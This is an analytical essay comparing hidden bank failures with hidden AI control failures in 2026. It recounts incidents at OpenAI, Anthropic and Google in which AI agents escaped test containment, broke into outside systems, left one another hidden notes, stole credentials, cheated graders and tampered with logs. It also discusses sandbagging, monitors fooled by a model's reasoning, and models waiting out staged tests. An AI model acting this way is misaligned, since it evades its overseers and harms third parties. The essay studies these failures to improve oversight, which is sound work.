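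The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The Return of the "Japan Premium"* notes that people questioned the solvency of the *jusen*, property lenders tied to the banks, as early as 1992. Yet for the next three years Japanese banks paid virtually no Japan premium, whatever their individual condition. The paper dates the change to August 1995, when Hyogo Bank failed. Until then the authorities had always arranged a rescue, usually by merging a failing bank into another. FlightGlobal puts the start a month earlier, after the finance ministry released new estimates of bad debts and reform plans that nobody thought adequate.

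Lenders already knew about the bad loans, so they were probably reacting more to the discovery that the government might let a bank fail. They also had new reason to distrust banks' accounts, since Hyogo had published only a small fraction of its bad loans. Peek and Rosengren, in *Determinants of the Japan Premium*, found evidence that this distrust mattered. The failure of the brokerage Yamaichi Securities, which had large undisclosed losses, contributed to a rise in the premium, but the failure of Hokkaido Takushoku Bank did not. Concrete action by the government lowered the premium.

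Even the size of the premium depended on the market in which it was measured. Hanajiri's *Three Japan Premiums in Autumn 1997 and Autumn 1998* distinguishes premiums for borrowing dollars, for borrowing yen and for swapping one currency for the other.

Still, the premium was a useful warning. It appeared more than two years before the failures of November 1997 and about three years before inspectors found two major banks insolvent. Foreign lenders reacted later than the best-informed critics but well before the losses were officially recognized.

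### Silicon Valley Bank

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a better test, because the bank had published its losses and its shares traded every day. It served technology start-ups and their investors, who deposited large sums during the boom of 2020 and 2021. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, mostly backed by the government. These bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, which was essentially the same problem the thrifts had faced.

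Accounting rules let the bank record bonds at cost if it intended to hold them to maturity and disclosed their market value. Its filing for the end of September 2022 showed that these bonds were worth about $15.9bn less than their recorded value, while its entire equity was about $15.8bn. Anyone who compared the two figures could see that the bank had almost no equity left at market prices.

Investors had noticed some trouble at the bank. Its shares lost about two-thirds of their value during 2022, falling from $678 to $230, although the slump in technology would have hurt the bank even without the bond losses. The shares then partly recovered, passing $300 in early February 2023 and closing at about $268 on 8 March. That price valued the company at roughly $16bn, about what its equity would have been worth if there had been no bond losses.

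That price may have been reasonable. Many customers kept large balances that earned no interest, and such deposits become more valuable to a bank as market rates rise. A bank with $80bn of these deposits saves $3.2bn a year if it would otherwise have to borrow the money at 4%. A few years of such savings could offset much of the loss on the bonds, but only if the depositors stayed. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so most of the money belonged to customers with good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

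On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21bn of other bonds at a loss of $1.8bn and wanted to raise new capital. The loss was small compared with the one it had disclosed months before. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40bn and the shares fell by 60%. The bank expected requests for another $100bn on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning. The government then guaranteed all its deposits, but shareholders lost almost everything.

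Supervisors had foreseen much of this. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own conduct, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had criticised its plans for coping with withdrawals in 2021 and downgraded its management in 2022. They intended to downgrade it for interest-rate risk too, but it failed first. The bank had breached its own limits on that risk on and off since 2017, and in 2022 it changed the assumptions in its model, which lowered the measured risk. The review concluded that supervisors hadn't grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. Supervisory ratings are confidential, so investors could see the loss figures but not the supervisors' opinion of the bank's management.

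Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2023), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, estimated the hidden losses at every American bank. They took the maturities of each bank's loans and securities from regulatory filings and applied the price declines of traded bonds with similar maturities. Across the system, assets were worth about $2.2tn less than book value, an average fall of roughly 10%.

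About a tenth of banks had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, relative to their size. Its funding set it apart, since only about 1% of banks relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. The estimates also showed that if half of all uninsured depositors had withdrawn their money, nearly 190 banks would have had too few assets left, at market value, to repay their insured depositors.

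A bank's share price may not fall until creditors start withdrawing their money, even if its losses are public and large enough to wipe out nearly all of its capital. AI developers have no depositors whose withdrawals could trigger such a fall.

### AI companies' share prices

Any price for a control failure would have to come from somewhere else, most obviously the value of the developers. Anthropic's valuation rose during the year of the incidents, from $965bn in a private funding round in May to about $1.5tn in November, when the company first sold shares to the public (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped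 its test environment.

Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55%, but sales were growing quickly too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8bn, up 45% in three months. The valuation might have risen further without the incidents, so the increase doesn't show that investors didn't care about them. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares before 19 November, so there is no public share price to check for the days after each disclosure.

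Chip makers did have daily share prices, and these moved at least once on safety news. On 14 September, after industry leaders backed calls to slow AI development, Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD fell 4%, and two makers of memory and storage chips fell about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Worries about revenue had a larger effect. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) attributes Nvidia's fall on 4 December to reports that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets and that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing. Anthropic's shares dropped more than 6% before trading opened on their second day, which Randall's *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (2026) links to doubts about the economics of AI.

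Journalists' explanations of a single day's trading deserve some scepticism, but if these are right, investors sold in September because a slowdown would mean fewer chip sales. The danger itself mattered to them only so far as it made a slowdown more likely. A hidden control failure would therefore not lower these prices if sales kept growing, whereas a developer's shares might fall if it recognised the failure and stopped.

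### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's offering documents warned about loss of control. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Anthropic said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models were getting better at circumventing oversight. It also said that agents might soon do more work than human reviewers could monitor.

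In one of the break-ins described in the filing, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points out that Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine both. Anthropic also said that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models learn to conceal their objectives, which is close to admitting that it might not know if its controls had failed.

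The warnings were public when investors bought the shares. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, after planning to sell 825 million at $70–78. The sceptics he quotes worried about the high valuation, the size of the market and the company's lead over competitors.

Investors may have considered the warnings and judged the risk small, or they may have skimmed 90 pages that they took for legal boilerplate. The warnings gave them little to calculate with, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's filing included a loss in dollars that a reader could subtract from its equity. A developer with excellent safeguards and one with none can both truthfully state that their models could act outside the company's control. Both also have a legal reason to do so, since investors may sue over risks that a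 company failed to mention.

Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

### Insurers

An insurer has to pay when something goes wrong, so its premiums could be a better signal of risk than a share price. If an insurer charged one developer three times as much as another for the same cover, outsiders could infer that it considered the first developer riskier.

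Insurers have mostly declined to quote a price for covering AI-related damage. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American states for permission to exclude it from general liability policies, and states approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to a policy. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a customer's products or finished work.

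These clauses concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and they do not distinguish a chatbot that libels someone from an agent that escapes its operator. They came too early to be a response to the incidents of mid-2026, since some took effect that January. Filings were increasing in July, but a lawyer Jergler interviewed said the standard clauses had started the boom.

The developers also have trouble buying insurance. In October 2025, Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits that insurers wouldn't fully cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance later did not cover all of a $1.5bn copyright settlement. Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the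 capacity to cover a catastrophe.

EconoFact attributes insurers' reluctance to cover AI partly to a lack of reliable data on past incidents for predicting future ones. Their withdrawal is therefore evidence of uncertainty more than of high risk. Insurers that withdraw also treat careful and careless customers alike, as the thrifts' insurer did by charging every thrift the same rate regardless of risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build a working market for AI insurance. If they succeeded, premiums might eventually provide some information about everyday failures.

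### Forecasting markets

On a forecasting market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a stated event happens. If a contract costs 40 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 40%. The event can be a specific danger, so the price can estimate that danger separately from a company's revenue.

In October 2026, traders on one such market, Polymarket, put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). OpenAI had recently paused its own training after a containment failure, so the price probably reflected concern about safety. But Anthropic could have paused as a precaution or under political pressure while its models were fully under control, or it could have lost control of them and kept training.

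A market on control failure itself has a different problem, because someone has to decide whether the failure happened. Suppose a contract pays $1 only if a failure becomes known within the year. If there is a 20% chance that a developer has lost control of a system, and a 10% chance that anyone would find out in that time, the contract is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 = 2 cents. It would also be worth 2 cents if the chance of failure were only 4% but half of all failures came to light. Traders therefore can't tell from the price alone whether the risk of failure is 4% or a much more worrying 20%.

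### Losses that nobody can collect on

Even with better information, these prices would reflect harm to other people only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it. Suppose a developer worth $100bn has a 1% chance of causing $1tn of damage. The expected harm is $10bn. But the developer can't pay more than it has, so the expected cost to shareholders is at most 1% of $100bn, or $1bn. If victims have only a one-in-five chance of proving their case in court, that maximum falls to $200m. The share price should then drop by at most 0.2%, even though the expected harm equals a tenth of the company's value.

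Stricter liability would bring these figures closer together, but only up to the value of what the company owns. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the dangers to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. Such a prospectus would at least describe the harm that the share price doesn't reflect.

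Even an investor who takes the risk of human extinction seriously has no reason to sell shares because of it. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. At 10%, a share that would otherwise pay $100 has an expected payoff of $90. A government bond that promises $100 also pays nobody if everyone is dead, so its expected payoff falls to $90 too, and the share is still worth as many bonds as before.

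Insurance and forecasting markets both fail to price the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim on a policy or collect on a bet.

Interest rates are a possible exception. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expected to die soon would save less, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. But people who expected AI to make them much richer would also save less. A rise in long-term rates could therefore mean that investors expected either a catastrophe or a boom.

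## What forces a hidden failure into the open

A forced settlement is an event that makes recognition unavoidable, whatever the people involved would prefer. A missed payment can be one, and so can a loss to an outsider who complains. But unpaid bills exposed very few of the insolvent thrifts. The thrifts kept paying for years, and the delay ended only after the money behind their deposit insurance ran out. This weakens the objection that the bank comparison is too hopeful because a bank eventually has to pay its bills, whereas an AI system that has escaped control has none to pay.

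### How the bill reached Congress

Insured thrifts could keep repaying old deposits with new ones, so each year's losses passed to the insurer, whose fund was much smaller than the eventual bill.

Runs in Ohio and Maryland in 1985 showed how quickly savers act when they don't trust the insurance on their deposits. Both states let some thrifts insure deposits through private funds instead of the federal one. That March, the collapse of a securities dealer cost Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati roughly as much as Ohio's whole fund contained. Savers rushed to withdraw their money, the run spread, and within two weeks the governor had closed about 70 thrifts, including sound ones. Maryland had a similar run in May. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured customers acted even faster in 2023. Withdrawals put all of these institutions through a real cash-flow test in a matter of days.

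The federal insurer lasted much longer. Government auditors declared it insolvent early in 1987, and that August Congress let it borrow $10.8bn, less than half of what the national commission estimated a clean-up would have cost in 1983. In 1988 the Bank Board disposed of about 200 thrifts, but it had so little cash that it paid the buyers largely in promissory notes, guarantees and tax breaks. This postponed the insurer's losses, much as the thrifts had postponed theirs. President George H. W. Bush proposed a rescue in February 1989, soon after taking office. In August, more than two years after the auditors' finding, Congress abolished the insurer and the Bank Board and gave a new agency $50bn to close thrifts.

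In Japan the decisive payments came due in November 1997. Sanyo Securities, a medium-sized brokerage, sought court protection on 3 November and then failed to repay money it had borrowed overnight from other financial firms. The sum was small, but it was the first default in the overnight lending market since the Second World War, and lenders began to refuse any borrower they doubted. Hokkaido Takushoku Bank could no longer fund itself and failed on 17 November. Yamaichi Securities failed a week later, and a regional bank two days after that. By February 1998 parliament had made ¥30 trillion of public money available.

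Earlier failures in Japan had not had this effect. Hyogo Bank's collapse in 1995 raised the price of borrowing abroad but did not force other banks' losses into the open. In 1996 the government spent ¥685bn of taxpayers' money on the *jusen*, which was so unpopular that politicians avoided asking for more. Sanyo's default was different because the lenders who lost money had no guarantee of repayment, and they could respond by refusing to lend to every other weak borrower.

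A hidden failure comes into the open when its losses reach someone who has to bear them, notices them and can't pass them on. Even insolvent banks went years without their losses reaching such a person, which is a reason to doubt that hidden AI failures will surface quickly. But an AI failure that hurts an outsider could surface much faster than a thrift's insolvency did, because no public fund keeps the victims quiet by compensating them.

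### Fifty-five days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the signs that staff saw and the decisions they made.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training runs try to get around their internet restrictions and start leaving one another notes in a shared store of software packages | None recorded |
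| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the notes, and cases of disallowed internet access | None recorded |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocks out the package store, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the store offline, revokes credentials and blocks the routes it knows about |
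| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route and break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders investigate |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and stops the evaluation |
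| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

Recognition came about 55 days after the first sighting and 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI learned of the break-in itself a week after it ended (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then about 700 agents had taken part.

Somebody had seen the problem 32 days before the June alert, but there is no sign that anyone with authority acted on it in that time. The information doesn't seem to have reached them. Staff found the agents' message board in May and again in June, yet OpenAI's report acknowledges that in early July its existence was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

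Over the next eight days, people whose job was to respond looked at the run and let it continue, which is the closest thing in the timeline to forbearance. They may have had a defensible reason. A cybersecurity evaluation asks agents to attack computers, so an alarm about agents probing a network could easily look like the test working as intended. Thrift supervisors had no such excuse, because anyone who did the arithmetic could tell an insolvent thrift from a healthy one.

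OpenAI acted from 5 July, but it addressed only part of the problem. Responders treated the episode as a software flaw, fixed it, and told the software's maker the next day. On 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. The failure from then on was mostly one of detection. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening.

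About 40 of the 55 days therefore passed between staff seeing a sign and the company first intervening. This supports the view that AI oversight will repeat the banks' delay, since better detection alone would not have helped much in June. OpenAI admits that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) more bluntly describes warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. Still, the delay lasted weeks, compared with more than six years for the thrifts.

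Waiting also seems to have made the problem worse. The research model that did most of the damage in July was trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. Sabin reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for using methods that OpenAI hadn't intended, which can reinforce them. If that happened here, the agents were learning from lapses that nobody had stopped, and the problem grew with delay, much as an insolvent thrift's debts grew when it paid interest on the interest it already owed.

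Two separate signs led OpenAI to discover its connection to the break-in. The alert of 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the break-in, but responders found the stolen credentials when they followed it up. Meanwhile, Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address in its own records. Either company would probably have worked out the connection without the other, given a little longer, so recognition didn't depend on a single lucky alert.

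However, the alarms were less secure than this suggests. According to Sabin, the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Nothing suggests that they used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting them, but agents that were concerned about human investigators might have tried.

### A search prompted by someone else's failure

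Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its own evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, because of what had happened at its competitor. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found the three break-ins, the earliest from April, among 141,006 runs.

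The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and finding it took about a day once somebody looked. On the strict definition, Anthropic's recognition lag was very short, because almost all of the delay came before anyone had observed a sign.

These cases also give less reason to expect that an outsider's loss will expose a failure. In the worst of them, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it in about an hour before the registry's own security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further in. When Anthropic contacted the victims, neither of the two organisations it could reach had noticed anything. Victims of a quiet break-in may not know that anything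 is wrong or who is responsible, whereas a depositor who can't withdraw money knows both at once.

The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was assembling files for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Preparing for the outside inspection was enough to expose the incident before the inspectors had read any of the files.

Anthropic recognised that there had been a failure before it correctly identified what kind. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. It later withdrew that reading. Its researchers reran the Claude Mythos 5 incident from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence became unambiguous. They concluded that the model had reasoned selectively towards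 the answer that let it continue. They also wrote that the company should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what it said.

### What triggered recognition in the autumn

Another case followed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run at OpenAI got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, the company had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

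Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert 15 minutes after the breach, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch didn't work. The rapid detection was an improvement on the summer, although Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) notes that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July were insufficient.

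Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did. In June, OpenAI's staff detected a problem and decided not to stop it. In September, the stopping mechanism was broken. By contrast, a supervisor who wants to close a thrift can always lock its doors.

In two other cases, the government or the public learned of a failure after the company did. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for Australia's Medicare statistics, then waited a month before telling the government by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google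 told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

The table separates the time before anyone saw a sign from the time after. For the last two cases, the known delay is how long the company took to tell others, which may be much longer than it took to act.

| Failure | Time unseen | Delay after the first sign | What triggered recognition or disclosure |
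|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, May | Up to 18 days | 55 days | Internal alert, and Hugging Face's loss |
| OpenAI's agents take over the package store, June | 1 day | 8 days | Outage |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Up to 3 months | About a day | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | About 7 months | Not published | Preparing files for METR |
| OpenAI's agent reaches a chatbot, September | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | Internal alert |
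| OpenAI's agent breaches the Australian portal | Not known | Government told after a month | OpenAI's own investigation |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | Not known | Public told after nearly two months | A newspaper's questions |

Sabin notes that Meta has also said its models broke into real systems during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

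Only one of these cases surfaced because of an outsider's loss, even though outsiders were harmed in most of them. The others surfaced because a company had good records and a reason to read them. Reading records is a less dependable trigger than a missed payment. It worked for Anthropic because a competitor had just had a very public failure, and it might not have worked in a year without one.

The law could bring failures into the open more regularly by making companies report them within a fixed time. Fischer and Presta describe the American rules. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a shorter usual limit of 72 hours. If these limits had run from the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due on 30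 June under the 72-hour limit and on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in, under California's 15-day limit.

It would not have triggered the reporting deadline, though. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident, which is essentially the same in all three states. The European Union requires reports of "serious incidents", and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether the rules required this. A deadline only helps with failures that somebody has already seen and that fit the definition.

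### The last clear warning, or one of many

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a report on the summer's events by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, calls the Hugging Face incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one route to loss of control. The report gives no probability or date for a severe case, and it reviews possible measures without recommending any. It notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Thrift supervisors, by contrast, could look for patterns in a national set of accounts.

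In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in a real system that summer. The panel's main conclusion is that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can reliably control more capable agents, which may understand their safeguards and plan around them.

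*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel lets OpenAI off too lightly by treating a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem inside the model and pushing ordinary company liability aside. The press release does concede that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. The timeline supports both readings, since the agents broke through barriers that OpenAI intended to be secure, and people at OpenAI saw them doing it.

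If Tucker and colleagues are right, courts might force settlements by making developers pay, but at present they would struggle to do so. Fischer and Presta explain that American computer-crime law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and that it is hard to say who intended the access when an agent acted alone. A victim would also have to notice the break-in before bringing a case.

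Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, has argued that the incident might be the last warning this clear. People could still reconstruct events because the agents, though trying hard to deceive, were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tests, and they spent most of their effort hiding that they had cheated, including by tampering with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators read, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. Similar agents that were a little more concerned with fooling human investigators would leave much less evidence.

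Cotra also expects that within about six months of the August investigation, agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because the agents looking for holes will be far more capable six months later. The investigation gives some idea of the difficulties human overseers would face. Three researchers had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They don't believe that this agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm it.

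Kapoor and Narayanan take the opposing view that warnings will keep coming, because they expect agents to fail visibly while they are still too clumsy to do serious harm. Events since August support this so far. Within three months of the investigators' report, OpenAI had another escape, and there were disclosures about an Australian government portal and three companies that Gemini had broken into. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence in its incidents. In a simulated version of the worst one, its newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

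But the later cases were all smaller than the summer's. Each of Anthropic's cases involved an agent working alone, and in the September escape one agent reached a chatbot. Cotra's claim is about warnings as clear as the Hugging Face break-in, so these smaller cases don't refute it.

The two positions are also more compatible than they look. Suppose that the number of serious failures doubles every year as companies use more agents, while the agents get better at hiding:

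| | Failures | Share that surface | Failures people see | Failures that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |

Warnings recur every year in this example, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict. But they come increasingly from the agents that are worst at hiding, and the falling number of visible failures looks like progress. The percentages are invented. The real outcome depends on whether agents get better at concealment faster than monitors get better at detection, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's monitoring missed a week-long intrusion in July but caught an escape within 15 minutes in September. Verma (2026) still judges, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

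### Failures that present no bill

In every failure in the table of triggers, an agent reached a computer it should not have. This leaves a trace in somebody's records, and often an injured party, but some of the failures that worry researchers most would leave neither.

If a model does safety research slightly worse than it could, nobody outside the company immediately loses anything, no service goes down, and the results look like the ordinary disappointments of research. Suppose an honest model succeeds in 20% of research projects and a model that is quietly holding back succeeds in 15%. To tell them apart by results alone, with the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a company would need about 900 comparable projects from each. At 100 projects a year per model, that would take nine years.

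AI researchers may work through 900 projects much faster than that, which would help. But the comparison also needs an equally capable model that the company already knows is honest. Without one, a 15% success rate might just mean the problems are hard.

An AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it presents a different difficulty. The harm that eventually exposes the failure may be enormous, but by then it is too late to correct the system.

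Overseers could try to expose such a system earlier by staging the opportunity it is waiting for. In Anthropic's simulations, however, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about inferring how they would act in a real situation. A patient system would have the same information and could choose not to act.

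Continuous monitoring doesn't require developers to stage anything, and it is probably their best substitute for a creditor. But a model's explanation can mislead a monitor, whereas a lender to an insolvent bank still knows it is owed money, however well the bank explains itself. Anthropic checked whether its new safeguards would have caught the incidents it already knew about. Monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen caught them reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too.

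Estimates based only on known cases can understate the typical delay, because failures that nobody has found have no end date and are left out. If half of all failures come to light within two months and the rest never do, the average delay among known cases will be at most two months, however long the others have lasted.

Anthropic's two searches can be used to estimate roughly how many incidents remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking how many fish in a later catch are marked. Anthropic found three incidents in its first search and four in its later, wider one, including the same three. If the searches were independent, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that few or none are left.

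They were not fully independent, since the same company designed both and both looked for signs of internet access. The estimate is therefore fairly good evidence about break-ins of that kind at that company. It can't be used to judge how often models hold back in their research without going online, which neither would have detected.

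## Whether AI developers have a thrift owner's reasons to carry on

Most of the AI failures of 2026 surfaced because a developer looked through its own records, so it matters a good deal whether developers want to find failures and would stop if they did. The owner of an insolvent thrift had strong reasons to carry on. An AI developer that has lost control of a system may also have strong reasons, but they can't be quite the same, since the developer may still be rich and solvent.

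### Gambling for resurrection

An insolvent thrift's owner can profit from a bet that loses money on average, because the gains go to the owner and the losses to the insurer. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose a thrift has assets worth 90 and owes 100 in insured deposits. If it stands still, the owner gets nothing and the insurer eventually pays the missing 10. The thrift could instead put everything into a property scheme that returns 130 with a probability of 0.2 and 60 otherwise. On average the scheme is worth

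0.2 × 130 + 0.8 × 60 = 74

That is 16 less than the assets the thrift already has, so nobody using only their own money would choose it.

| | Assets afterwards | Owner gets | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Gamble succeeds (20%) | 130 | 30 | 0 |
| Gamble fails (80%) | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Gamble, on average | 74 | 6 | 32 |

The owner is 6 better off by gambling and the insurer is 22 worse off. The difference is the 16 that the scheme wastes.

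George Akerlof and Paul Romer argued in *Looting* (1993) that some thrift owners weren't gambling, because they could profit even if every investment failed. This is possible when the accounts allow a thrift to pay out more than it is worth. For example, a thrift might lend $100m to build an office block, plus $15m to cover its own fees and the first two years' interest. It pays itself the $15m, records it as income and hands part of it to the owner as dividends, although the borrower has so far paid nothing. When the project collapses in the third year, the insurer is left with the bad loan and the owner keeps the dividends.

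A gambler wants the office block to succeed, but a looter only needs to be paid before it fails. Akerlof and Romer pointed out that many thrifts hadn't done basic checks on their borrowers, which makes little sense if the owners hoped the loans would be repaid.

Owners have less reason to gamble when their bank has a valuable franchise, which is the future profit it can expect from its licence, branches and customers. The owner loses that profit if the bank fails. Suppose a thrift with assets of 110 and liabilities of 100 is offered the same gamble, which has a 20% chance of adding 40 and otherwise loses 30. Without a franchise, declining leaves the owner with 10, and gambling is also worth 0.2 × (150 − 100) = 10. If the franchise is worth another 15, declining is worth 25 and gambling only 0.2 × 65 = 13.

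Michael Keeley tested this idea on large American banking groups in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). Groups that the stock market valued highly relative to their assets, a sign of a valuable franchise, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. Keeley concluded that growing competition had reduced the value of bank franchises and encouraged banks to take more risk.

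### A solvent developer's choice

Leading AI developers have very valuable franchises, so Keeley's evidence suggests they should be careful. But a bank that stops growing for a year keeps most of its customers, whereas an AI developer that stops for a year may lose its customers to rivals with better models.

The following figures are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real company. A solvent developer has found signs that it may not control one of its systems. The company is worth 200 if it carries on without a disaster and 150 if it halts. Carrying on has a 5% chance of causing harm of 10,000, of which the developer can pay at most 200, its entire worth.

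| | Developer expects | Expected loss that others bear |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 150 | 0 |
| Carry on | 0.95 × 200 = 190 | 0.05 × (10,000 − 200) = 490 |

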